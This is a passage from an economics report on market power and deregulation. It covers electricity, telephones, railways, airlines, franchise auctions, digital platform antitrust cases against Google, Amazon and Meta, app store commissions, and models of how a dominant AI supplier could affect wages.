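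Power stations became more efficient. Nuclear plants that utilities had sold produced about 10% more electricity than those still regulated, an increase worth about $2.5 billion a year. It is much less clear whether customers gained, partly because the reform changed how prices are set. Regulated prices follow the average cost of all a utility's power stations, while market prices follow the cost of the most expensive station needed at the time, which usually burns gas. When gas prices nearly tripled in the early 2000s, the owners of nuclear and coal plants could charge much more although their costs had hardly changed.

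The answer therefore depends on the year. Borenstein and Bushnell compared average retail electricity prices (in cents per kilowatt-hour) in states where independent companies produced at least 40% of the electricity by 2012 with those in the other states.

| | 1997 | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with many independent producers | 8.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Other states | 5.7 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

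Between 1997 and 2007, electricity prices rose by about 3.2 cents in the first group and 1.6 cents in the second. Gas then became cheap again, and over the next five years electricity prices rose only in the second group. Borenstein and Bushnell conclude that gas prices and new technology affected bills far more than restructuring did.

MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, attribute higher prices to market power. They matched each of 78 utilities in deregulated states with three utilities elsewhere that had been similar in size, fuel costs and types of power station in 1994, and compared how prices and costs changed in the two groups up to 2016. A new technology or a jump in gas prices should affect similar utilities in similar ways, so the comparison removes much of their effect.

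From 2006 to 2011, prices in deregulated areas were on average 1.26 cents per kilowatt-hour higher than the comparison predicted, or 16% of the 1999 price. Over the whole period after 1999, efficiency improved and fuel costs in these areas fell by 0.69 cents relative to the others. The gap between the retail price and the cost of fuel therefore widened by about 1.5 cents, and more than 60% of that increase came from generators' sales to retailers. MacKay and Mercadal cite a study of Britain's reforms in the 1990s that also found that costs fell while prices barely changed.

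Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* objects that "deregulated" covers very different reforms, from Oregon's limited wholesale competition to Texas's full retail competition. It also points out that the gap between price and fuel cost includes charges for transmission lines and the cost of early contracts for renewable power. If spending on lines grew faster in deregulated states, MacKay and Mercadal would count the increase as market power.

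The price difference also shrank. MacKay and Mercadal's averages imply that it had fallen to about 0.7 cents in 2012–2016, and *Retail Electricity Market Restructuring and Retail Rates* (Rose, Tarufelli and Upton, 2024) found no difference twelve years after restructuring. Gas prices probably explain much of the difference's rise and fall, but they don't easily explain why customers failed to benefit from lower fuel costs.

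The results of other comparisons depend heavily on method. Power for Tomorrow's *Pricing Data Confirms Families Pay More in Deregulated Electricity States* reports that households paid 21.8 cents in deregulated states in 2024 and 14.2 cents elsewhere. But the states that later deregulated were already a third more expensive in 1994, so the gap is weak evidence that deregulation raised prices. AIER describes a Texas study in which Hartley, Medlock and Jankovska adjusted for wages and wholesale prices and found that retail prices fell in all five competitive areas. Their method can show whether retailers compete, but it treats an inflated wholesale price as an ordinary cost.

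California had the worst experience. Wholesale prices soared in 2000 and 2001, and generators charged about twice their marginal cost although none had more than 10% of the market. With shares that small, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be below 1,000, which is normally considered a sign of competition. But companies could not store much electricity, and customers hardly reduced their use when wholesale prices rose. When nearly every power station was needed to meet demand, even a small company could charge a very high price. The utilities also had almost no long-term contracts to protect them from these prices.

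### The AT&T break-up and the fibre crash

Until 1984, AT&T provided nearly all long-distance calls in the United States and owned the local networks that served most homes. A rival such as MCI could build its own long-distance network with microwave towers, but it needed AT&T's local wires to reach customers. To settle an antitrust case, AT&T split off its local networks into seven regional companies, which had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms.

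AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to roughly half by the mid-1990s, and prices fell by about half after inflation. Competition explains only part of the fall in prices, because regulators also cut the access charge that long-distance carriers paid local companies for each minute, from about 17 cents in 1984 to 7 cents by the early 1990s. Households paid for part of this cut through a new monthly fee, which reached $3.50 per line in 1989.

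William Taylor and Lester Taylor separated the two effects in *Postdivestiture Long-Distance Competition in the United States* (1993) by subtracting access charges from AT&T's prices. They found that lower access charges could account for all of the fall in AT&T's prices since the break-up. Paul MacAvoy, in *The Failure of Antitrust and Regulation to Establish Competition in Long-Distance Telephone Services* (1996), found that profit margins had widened in the early 1990s even while AT&T was losing customers. He suspected tacit collusion among AT&T, MCI and Sprint, which had to file their prices publicly and could easily watch one another. Other economists disputed both findings.

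Prices fell much further once companies had built too many networks. In the late 1990s, investors expected internet traffic to grow far faster than it did, and several companies laid fibre-optic cable along the same routes. New equipment also let each fibre carry many signals at once. Narayanan and Kapur report that capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, or more than fivefold a year on average, and that the crash wiped out about $2 trillion of market value. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

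The original builders' fibre cables stayed in the ground, and new owners bought them for a fraction of what they had cost to build. The new owners could then charge prices so low that they would have ruined the builders. Technology had lowered the cost of carrying data, but the glut pushed prices below even the new full cost, so customers received the entire saving and were also subsidised by investors' losses. A glut of AI chips would probably end sooner, because chips become outdated within a few years, while fibre can last for decades.

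The industry then consolidated. SBC, one of the regional companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and Verizon bought MCI the following year. T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint in 2020 reduced the number of national mobile networks from four to three. The government approved the deal on the understanding that Dish, a satellite television company, would build a new fourth network. In 2025, Dish's parent company agreed to sell much of the radio spectrum for that network to AT&T.

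### Railway cartels and the Staggers Act

Railways had faced the problem of duplicate networks a century earlier. Narayanan and Kapur cite an estimate that American railways produced direct and indirect returns of 15% a year on their capital up to 1860. Profits fell as companies built competing lines. A railway with half-empty trains gains from any customer who pays more than the small cost of carrying them, so rivals could cut prices far below what they needed to pay for the track. In March 1887, a price war briefly cut the fare from Kansas City to Los Angeles to $1.

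The railways responded by forming cartels. The Joint Executive Committee, formed in 1879, set prices and market shares for freight between Chicago and the east coast. Robert Porter examined its weekly records in *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983) and found that periods of high prices alternated with price wars. So the same few companies, running the same trains, could charge very different prices from one month to the next.

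Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to control railway rates. Over time, it also protected railways from one another and, from 1935, limited competition from lorries. Peltzman describes a 1972 survey of research which found that regulation typically raised prices and reduced output in transport industries that would otherwise have been competitive. Despite this protection, several large railways were bankrupt by the 1970s. Railways had to keep running unprofitable lines and could not freely change their prices.

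In *Economic Performance in Regulated and Unregulated Environments* (1981), Douglas Caves, Laurits Christensen and Joseph Swanson compared Canadian and American railways to separate the effects of regulation and technology. Canadian railways used much the same equipment as American ones but had more freedom to set prices, especially after 1967. Productivity on the Canadian railways grew considerably faster, which suggests that American regulation held back the use of existing technology.

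The Staggers Act of 1980 gave American railways similar freedom. They closed lines, signed private contracts with customers and cut their staff from about 460,000 to 170,000 in twenty years. Freight rates fell by more than 40% after inflation, so customers received a large part of the savings, partly because the railways had to compete with lorries and each other.

Mergers also reduced the number of large railways from about forty in 1980 to seven by the early 2000s, with two dominating the west of the country and two the east. Rates began to rise in real terms around 2004. Expensive fuel and crowded tracks explain part of the rise, but a mine or grain elevator with only one railway nearby has little protection against high rates. The regulator can normally review a rate only if it exceeds 180% of the shipment's variable cost and the customer has no good alternative. In July 2025, Union Pacific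 announced it would buy Norfolk Southern, which would create the first coast-to-coast railway.

### Airlines and the threat of entry

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge, but it had no authority over flights within a single state. Michael Levine noticed in *Is Regulation Necessary?* (1965) that flights within California cost about half as much as interstate flights of similar length. The airlines flew similar planes, so technology could not explain the difference.

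Congress removed most of these controls in 1978. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in *The Evolution of the Airline Industry* (1995) that fares were about a fifth lower than they would have been under regulation. They updated the board's old pricing formula for later changes in costs and compared the result with actual fares. This step matters because fares had also fallen before 1978, as jets replaced propeller planes. The estimate assumes regulated airlines would have had the same costs, so it could be too low if competition made airlines more efficient.

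The threat of new competitors held down air fares, but less than supporters of deregulation had expected. Severin Borenstein showed in *Hubs and High Fares* (1989) that airlines charged more at airports they dominated. Supporters had expected airline routes to be contestable, meaning that even a monopolist on a small route would have to keep its fares close to cost, because a rival could move a plane there within days. But a newcomer also needed gates, landing slots and connecting flights, and had to win over customers who were collecting another airline's loyalty points. The existing airline could cut its fares as soon as the newcomer arrived, so the newcomer could not count on making a profit.

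The threat of entry did lower fares when it came from a particular company that was ready to enter. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied routes where Southwest, a low-cost airline, had begun flying from both airports but not yet between them. In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008), they found that more than half of Southwest's total effect on rivals' fares came before it started flying the route.

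Airline deregulation produced few lasting competitors. MacKay and Mercadal note that concentration rose after the first fall in fares and kept rising. Four mergers between 2008 and 2013 left American, Delta, United and Southwest with about 80% of US domestic traffic. But high concentration has not made airlines especially profitable. Narayanan and Kapur put the typical net margin at 2–4%, often too little to cover the cost of capital.

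### Bidding for the right to be the monopolist

Harold Demsetz suggested another way to deal with natural monopoly in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). Even if one company should serve the whole market, many companies can compete to be that company. The government can hold an auction and choose whoever promises customers the lowest price.

Left alone, the automated coat factory would charge $55 a coat. If several companies bid to supply the region before anyone had built a factory, the winner would have to offer its break-even price of about $23, and the region would still pay for only one factory. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, quote the British reformer Edwin Chadwick, who argued as early as 1859 that companies should bid to supply all of London's water and suggested that they might do so for about two pence a week per house.

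Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg replied that holding the auction is easier than writing and enforcing the contract. The contract must specify quality as well as price, because a low price is worth little if the water is dirty. The winner needs a long contract to recover its investment, but nobody can foresee everything that will happen in twenty years, so the contract also needs rules for audits, price changes and disputes. The people who apply those rules end up doing the job of a regulator. Goldberg concluded that the problems were "intrinsic to the service" and would appear under either system.

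Williamson's main example was Oakland, California, which in 1970 offered a 15-year cable television contract to whichever company bid the lowest monthly fee for basic service. The city and the winner soon disagreed about prices, quality and delays. Oakland could in theory have given the network to another company, but was unable or unwilling to.

Larger studies of cable television were more favourable to auctions. Robin Prager examined 92 communities in Massachusetts and found that most auctions attracted enough bidders and that winners did not routinely break their promises. Mark Zupan found lower prices where more companies had bid. But over a fifth of the communities in Prager's later national survey reported serious disputes, delays, poor quality or other problems. Only 7 of 3,516 communities nationwide had replaced their cable company when its contract ended. This may mean most were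 satisfied, but it also suggests that a company with cables already in the ground is very hard to replace.

Evidence from Latin America is more discouraging. Guasch examined more than 1,000 contracts that governments awarded between 1985 and 2000, mostly by auction. Companies and governments renegotiated 30% of them. The share was 55% in transport and 74% in water. The first renegotiation came after an average of 2.2 years, although the contracts were meant to last 15 to 30. In a later count presented by Benitez, the overall share was 68%.

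Renegotiation was much rarer, at 8%, for contracts that governments awarded without competition. One likely reason is that competing bidders offered prices they did not expect to honour and relied on getting better terms once the government depended on them. Governments also broke promises, for example by cancelling agreed price rises before an election. On average, customers lost from the changes.

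### Networks, access rules and speed of entry

Mobile phone companies provide some of the best evidence on how many competing networks a country needs. Christos Genakos, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven compared 33 countries between 2002 and 2014 in *Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications* (2018). New phones and equipment reached these countries at about the same time, so differences in how prices changed are more likely to reflect competition. They estimated that an average merger from four networks to three raised customers' bills by about 16%. Each remaining company also invested about 19% more, but total investment did not clearly rise.

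A second network can be worthwhile even where a single network would be cheaper to build. *Retail Electric Competition and Natural Monopoly* reviews research on American towns where two electricity companies have overlapping wires, and reports substantially lower prices and costs. If that is right, competition saved these towns more than the extra wires cost. But such towns are unusual and may differ from others in ways that also affect prices.

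Where only one network exists, competition depends on the terms on which other companies can use it. After the AT&T break-up, rules let dozens of long-distance companies reach homes through a single local wire. In 1996, Congress tried to create competition for local calls in the same way, by making the regional phone companies lease parts of their networks to rivals. The regional companies fought the rules in court for years. After regulators withdrew the most important leasing rights in 2004 and 2005, many of the rivals that depended on them shrank or disappeared.

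Low prices today can also damage service later if investors stop trusting the regulator. Crocker and Masten describe a study by Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller of telecoms in several countries, which found that private companies kept investing only where laws and courts limited regulators' power to change the rules. Because a company can't take back the cables it has laid, a government can win votes by forcing prices too low to cover their cost. The company can then stop maintaining and extending them.

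New competitors also have to arrive quickly enough to matter. MacKay and Mercadal found that higher margins attracted few new electricity generators, and that concentration among generators stayed high between 1995 and 2015. A power station takes years to plan and build, and its owner can't move it if prices fall. In France, by contrast, the company Free entered the mobile market in January 2012 with a network that reached only about a quarter of the population. It had an agreement to use Orange's network for the rest, and offered an unlimited plan for €19.99 a month. Its three rivals had already launched cheaper brands in 2011.

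## Prices and competition on digital platforms

Google's share of American searches rose from about 80% in 2009 to about 90% in 2020, even though entry ought to be much easier in search than in electricity or air travel. A new search engine does not have to lay cables or book airport gates, and anyone can switch to it in seconds. Google is a platform, a company that brings different groups together, in this case people who search, websites and advertisers. Platforms can serve an extra customer at almost no cost, so they are a good place to see what happens to prices when marginal cost is close to zero.

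### How platforms become hard to avoid

Many platforms have network effects, which means each user gets more from the service as others join. Suppose a messaging service is worth 10 cents a month to someone for each friend who uses it. If 40 friends use one service and 10 use another, the first is worth $4 a month and the second $1. The smaller service would have to be at least $3 a month better in some other way to win that person over. Network effects protect the leader less when people can easily use both services. On a marketplace, network effects work between two groups, because sellers attract buyers, who in turn attract more sellers.

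Google also relied on default settings. In 2021, it paid $26.3 billion to Apple and other companies, mostly to be the default search engine. Microsoft's Bing is the default on Microsoft's Edge browser and handles about 80% of searches there, although people who dislike Bing may avoid Edge.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested why people stay with Google in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), using some data from Microsoft. Asking people to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But after the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many people never switched back after the researchers made Bing their default. Inattention and lack of experience with rivals therefore seem to matter more than the trouble of switching.

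A leading search firm can strengthen its lead by using data on which results people click to improve its search engine. The judge in the government's search case found that Google collects as much of this data in 13 months as Bing does in 17.5 years. Additional data improves results less and less, though. Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google's data would make Bing's results only slightly better.

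Amazon has a further advantage because it sells in the marketplace it runs. It decides the order products appear in and can see what its competitors sell. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay found that Amazon's own brands ranked higher in search results than similar products. That doesn't prove that buyers are worse off, because a shop's own brands are often cheap.

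### What would carry over to automated production

Network effects could protect a maker of household robots if most repair shops and software developers worked only with the most popular model. They would not protect an automated coat factory, because a coat keeps its owner just as warm if nobody else buys one. Usage data could also help a robot maker whose machines learn from one another's mistakes. Defaults would matter if families let a personal AI agent do their shopping.

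Control of a marketplace could matter for almost any product. In the earlier example, thirty competing factories that make coats for $10 each charge $12.90. Suppose they can reach buyers only through one platform, which keeps half of the price. A factory must now charge $20 to cover its $10 cost, so it behaves as if each coat cost $20 to make. The price rises to about $22.60, of which the platform gets $11.30. Competition still limits the factories' markup, but the platform takes much of what buyers would have gained from automation.

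### Who pays when the service is free

Advertisers pay for Google search, which is free to users. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) puts Google's advertising sales at nearly $400 billion a year. If an insurer spends $100 on adverts to win each new customer, it has to recover that money from its premiums. People therefore pay some of the cost of free search through the prices of other things.

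Platforms can also make users worse off by lowering quality, for example by showing more adverts or offering less privacy. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed 11% more adverts in 2024, while the number of people who used its apps each day rose by 5%. That is about 6% more adverts per person, though people may also have spent more time on the apps. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon deliberately filled its search results with irrelevant adverts because they were profitable.

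There is good evidence that adverts bother users less than one might expect. Facebook has kept a small random group of users free of adverts for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 50,000 users on how much money they would need to give up Facebook for a month. The median was about $32 for users who saw adverts and $31 for those who did not. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, and the experiment did not measure how much adverts add to the prices of other products.

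On marketplaces and app stores, the charge falls on sellers first.

| Platform | Share of the sale it takes |
|---|---|
| Apple and Google app stores, standard | 30% |
| Apple and Google app stores, smaller developers | 15% |
| ONE store, South Korea | 20%, or 5% if the developer uses another payment system |
| Apple, US purchases through a link to the web | 0% at present |
| Google's advertising exchange | About 20% |
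| Amazon, including delivery and adverts | About 50% |

The Amazon figure comes from *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026), which cites research by Knox's own organisation, a critic of Amazon, and by the research firm Marketplace Pulse. The figure overstates what sellers pay for access to Amazon's customers. In Marketplace Pulse's breakdown, the basic commission is only about 15% of the sale, and much of the rest of the figure is for storage and delivery, which a seller would have to pay for elsewhere too.

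A platform's fees can also raise prices on other websites. Suppose a seller charges $100 for a coffee grinder on Amazon and keeps $50. On its own website, where delivery and advertising cost $25, it could charge $80 and keep $55, which would be better for both the seller and the buyer. But if Amazon moves the grinder down its search results whenever it finds a lower price elsewhere, the seller may decide to charge $100 on both sites. The FTC accuses Amazon of penalizing sellers in roughly this way.

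### The two Google cases

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text adverts beside search results, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine. He also found that Google could raise the price of these adverts without regard to what its rivals charged. Although people searched for free, advertisers were therefore exposed to Google's market power.

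The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused in September 2025, but he banned exclusive contracts, including those for Google's AI products, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Google can still pay to be the default search engine. Mehta worried that banning these payments would hurt the companies that receive them, and he thought AI chatbots had begun to give Google real competition.

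Both sides have appealed. According to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), Google argues that it won customers lawfully, by competing on the merits. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states in the case want Google's payments for default status to end, because Google could otherwise use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy that status in future. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

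The second case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised both the exchange where this space is auctioned and the tool that websites use to offer it. Google had also tied the two together, so that websites needed its tool to make full use of its exchange.

The government wanted Google to sell both, but in September 2026 Brinkema refused this too. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, explains that the judge thought a sale would be too complicated, noted that the government had not found a buyer, and expected that AI might disrupt the market anyway. Google must instead let competing exchanges connect to its tool on equal terms and give them the same real-time data. A monitor and a technical committee will check this for six years, though the government had requested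 fifteen.

The disagreement is about whether anyone can police such rules. Justice Department lawyers warned that Google could still manipulate its algorithms in ways outsiders would struggle to detect. Google replied that its exchange handles 55 million requests a second and that a sale might break it. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reports that the European Commission, unlike Brinkema, thinks the same conduct means Google must sell part of the business. Google is appealing against the American verdict, and the Justice Department has left room for its own appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix*.

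Investors don't seem to expect these remedies to cost Google much. ABC News reports that shares in its parent company, Alphabet, rose 45% in the year after the search remedy. Enthusiasm for Google's AI probably explains a lot of the increase, so the share price is only rough evidence of what investors expect from the remedies.

### Amazon's trial and the government's defeat against Meta

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023, and no court has yet decided whether it broke the law. They say Amazon punishes sellers who charge less elsewhere and in effect makes sellers use its warehouses if they want their products to qualify for Prime, its fast delivery programme. Amazon says it is simply declining to promote bad deals and has many competitors. Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page that supports the lawsuit, puts Amazon's share of American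 online sales at 37.6%. Its share of all retail sales is far smaller, so how dominant it appears depends heavily on whether the market includes physical shops.

*Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that a judge will hear the case in Seattle from 29 March 2027. The FTC and 22 states filed another lawsuit in 2026, alleging that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360, *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*).

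The government lost its case against Meta. The FTC argued that Meta had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. On this definition, Meta's main rival was Snapchat. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube, and so does not have a monopoly.

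Boasberg relied partly on natural experiments. When Meta's apps stopped working for several hours in 2021, people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, people turned to Facebook and Instagram. The apps had also become more alike. Meta now says friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

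These facts are good evidence that people treat the apps as substitutes when they want entertainment, but weaker evidence that they do so when keeping in touch with friends. Someone who watches more videos during an outage has not found another way to see a cousin's wedding photos. Boasberg also considered whether Meta had a monopoly in 2025, which does not settle whether buying Instagram harmed competition in the years before TikTok arrived. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* reports that in October 2026 the FTC was still asking an appeal court to revive the case.

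American agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, including two against Google (Law360, *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*).

### Do buyers gain when platforms cut their fees?

In March 2024, Apple offered developers in the European Union lower commissions in response to the Digital Markets Act. This law requires large platforms to open parts of their business to competitors, for example by allowing other app stores. Under the new terms, the standard commission was 20% instead of 30%, but developers of very popular apps also had to pay €0.50 for many installations.

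*What Happens to App Prices When Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees?* (Choi, 2025) compared the prices of about 21,000 products in the three months before and after developers accepted terms with lower commissions. Apple paid for the study. Developers saved €20.1 million but kept or raised prices on 91% of products. One dating app kept its subscription at €11.76, and its income from each sale rose from €8.23 to €9.41. It could have charged €10.29 and earned as much per sale as before.

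Some of the few price cuts probably had nothing to do with the commission. Among developers who accepted the terms in September 2024, 7% of prices fell afterwards. Choi found that 4% of the same developers' prices fell a year earlier, when nothing had changed. Results over eight months were similar.

The finding is plausible despite Apple's interest in it, but it is narrower than its headline suggests. Developers chose whether to accept the terms, and the data excludes prices on the web and in other app stores, where the Act was meant to create competition. The blog post *Apple-Funded Study on EU Alternative App Store Business Terms* collects criticism of the study, including the point that €20 million is worth much more to a group of small developers than to Apple.

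App prices would barely move because a developer who pays a 30% commission keeps 70% of its revenue at any price. If an extra subscriber costs nothing to serve, the price that brings in the most revenue is the same whether the developer keeps 70% or 80%. The earlier example of the sole coat seller shows how production costs change this.

| Cost of making a coat | Price with no commission | Price with a 30% commission |
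|---|---|---|
| $60 | $80 | $93 |
| $10 | $55 | $57 |
| $0 | $50 | $50 |

As automation drives marginal costs towards zero, cutting a percentage fee would help a monopolist's customers less and less. But the thirty competing coat factories would cut their price from $22.60 to $12.90 if the platform dropped its 50% fee. Lower fees can also help buyers over time by making new products worth developing. Iowa State University economist Yu (2024) found in a simulation that capping commissions for music apps encouraged innovation. When the simulated platform added a fixed fee per sale, which acts like a production cost, developers passed part of it on to users.

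South Korea provides a weaker test of lower fees, because most developers who switched payment systems there saved almost nothing. In 2021, it became the first country to stop app stores from forcing developers to use the stores' own payment systems. Apple and Google complied but still took 26% from most developers who used another system, and these developers also had to pay someone else to process the payments. In *Early Evidence on the Effects of Open Mobile In-App Payment Systems* (2025), Chang and Miller compared Apple's Korean app market with those of other countries and found no substantial change in installations or revenue. Oregon Consumer Justice, a consumer advocacy group, supported the research.

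Apple tried something similar in the United States. After a court ordered it to let developers link to other ways to pay, it charged 27% on those purchases. The right to use another payment system is worth little if the platform can charge whatever it likes for it. A judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and banned the fee. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) explains that an appeal court upheld the contempt finding but said Apple could charge for certain necessary costs once a judge approves a rate. Apple has proposed 5% to 15%, while Epic Games, which brought the case, says it should be zero. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027.

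Other evidence suggests that buyers can gain more. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled in 2025 that Apple had overcharged developers, and that developers had passed 50% of the overcharge on to users. The tribunal needed a figure to award damages to about 36 million people, so the 50% is a judgment based on competing expert evidence rather than a measurement. In 2020, Epic cut the price of a bundle of virtual money from $9.99 to $7.99 for players who paid it directly. Epic was about to sue Apple and wanted to make a point, but it also had a commercial reason, because a visible discount persuades buyers to pay directly.

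Platforms can recover lost fees elsewhere. *Content Quality Provision and Welfare Implications of Digital Platform Commission Fees* models a platform that raises the price of its devices when it earns less commission, which can leave users worse off. A 2024 study by Li and Wang, discussed in Platform Papers' *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, found that independent restaurants lost orders and chains gained them after American cities capped the fees that delivery apps charge independents. The apps had responded by recommending chains more often and raising delivery fees for customers.

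The Digital Markets Act has had some effect on what people use. Mozilla reported that daily users of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France after Apple had to show people a list of browsers. Firefox started from a very small share, and Mozilla has an interest in the policy. Google, which opposes parts of the Act, said that the changes it made to comply had cut free clicks to hotels' booking sites by up to 30% and sent people to large booking services instead.

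### Leaders that lost ground

Platform dominance does not always last. MySpace was the largest American social network until Facebook overtook it, and TikTok later drew people away from Facebook without copying their networks of friends. TikTok chose videos based on what each person liked, so new users could enjoy it without knowing anyone there. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, criticises both Google rulings but acknowledges that Google first beat AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos with a better search engine.

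Large companies still compete with each other in cloud computing. Amazon created the modern market in 2006. In late 2025 it still led with a share of about 29%, ahead of Microsoft with 20% and Google with 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. Amazon's basic price for storing a gigabyte for a month fell from 15 cents in 2006 to 2.3 cents in 2016, then stayed there for years, although the cost of storage equipment kept falling. The UK's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switch suppliers each year. Competition for new customers may therefore bring little benefit to existing ones.

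AI chatbots are the most serious challenge to Google's search engine so far. An Apple executive testified in 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time, and suggested that people were using AI instead. Google replied that its total searches were still growing. Montoya thinks the judges were wrong to count on AI to weaken Google, since Google has built its own AI into search. The chatbots show that a new technology can get around a lead in search data, but Google was one of the few companies that could afford to develop them.

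Large platforms have also brought buyers clear benefits. Using data from the software company Adobe, Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow found in *Internet Rising, Prices Falling* (2018) that online inflation between 2014 and 2017 was about one percentage point a year lower than official price indexes showed for the same kinds of goods. Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith estimated in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (2003) that buyers gained seven to ten times as much from access to obscure books online as from the lower prices of online bookshops. Both studies compare online shopping with what came before, so they don't show whether buyers would have gained more from several strong platforms than from one.

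Free services can also be worth a great deal to people. In a 2019 study by Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, the median American said they would need about $17,500 a year to give up all search engines. Economists usually treat such a figure as a benefit to users, but it also measures how bad people think their alternatives would be.

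## What market power over automation does to wages and output

A company that controls a technology other firms need can affect wages as well as prices. If an AI supplier charges a high price, firms automate less and some people keep jobs they would otherwise have lost. But everyone also pays more for goods, and the supplier keeps part of the saving from automation as profit. No country yet depends on a dominant AI supplier, so nearly all the evidence comes from formal models, whose results differ on who loses.

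### Wages when markets are competitive

In competitive markets, new machines usually raise the average wage. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that this happens if machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show investment goods becoming relatively cheaper. The fuller working paper (Caselli and Manning, 2017) adds that at least one kind of worker gains even if this condition fails, and that all workers gain if they can move freely between occupations. The proofs assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that the interest rate stays constant, and that every market is perfectly competitive.

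Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) recounts a simpler version that Herbert Simon published in 1965. Under competition, the price of a good just covers the work and capital that go into it:

price = wage × hours + (1 + interest rate) × capital

Suppose a good sells for $100, takes 5 hours of work and uses up $50 of capital, on which investors want 10% interest. Capital then costs $55, leaving $45 for workers, or $9 an hour. If a new machine cuts the work to 2.5 hours, firms expand and compete for workers, who are the only input in fixed supply, until the $45 pays for 2.5 hours of work and the wage has doubled to $18 an hour.

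This result can fail if capital is scarce. Suppose the new method takes 1 hour and $80 of capital. At 10% interest the wage would be $12. But if there is too little capital for every firm to switch, firms bid up the interest rate until the two methods cost the same. That happens at about 14%, where the wage is $8.57, less than before. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll said that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had overturned the result by limiting the supply of capital in this way. The gains could also go to owners of some other scarce input, such as a rare metal that robots need.

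This result can also fail if automation weakens competition. Caselli and Manning find that workers still gain if markups stay constant, but may lose if new technology raises them. If the owners of the machine that halves the work can charge 1.4 times their costs, only $71 of each $100 in sales goes to inputs. Capital gets $55 of that, and workers get $6.57 an hour instead of the $18 they would earn without the markup. At any markup above 1.29, workers earn less than the $9 an hour they earned before the machine.

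The average wage can rise while labour's share of output falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that labour's share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages. It attributes 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. Its proof also assumes a competitive economy.

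Even without market power, the benchmark applies less well to near-total automation, because workers gain in it by being scarce. If robots could do everything people do, Caselli and Manning's long-run result would be wages of zero and prices of zero. They call this total abundance, and say their method cannot describe how an economy would get there. Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, wages keep rising if capital accumulates fast enough relative to automation. Otherwise, wages eventually collapse to a floor set by the productivity of machines.

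### A supplier that charges for access and for use

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge each firm an access fee to use AI at all and a usage fee for each unit of output it makes with AI.

Some industries in the model can use AI (for example, insurance and software) and others cannot (for example, care homes and restaurants). Firms in the AI-using industries sell slightly different products, and new firms enter as long as they can cover their fixed costs. A firm that adopts AI stops employing unskilled workers. These workers all have to find work in the industries that cannot use AI, which can push their wages down.

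The monopolist can charge only so much before firms go back to the old method. The highest usage fee firms will accept is

*c* × (*F*/(*F* + *φ*))^(1/(*σ* − 1)) − *h*

where *c* is the unit cost of the old method at the wages that prevail once rivals have adopted AI, *F* is a firm's ordinary fixed cost, *φ* is the access fee and *h* is the cost of the skilled work that each unit still needs. The last symbol, *σ*, is the percentage of sales a firm loses if it alone raises its price by 1%. Displaced workers' poor alternatives limit the fee, because their low wages make the old method cheaper.

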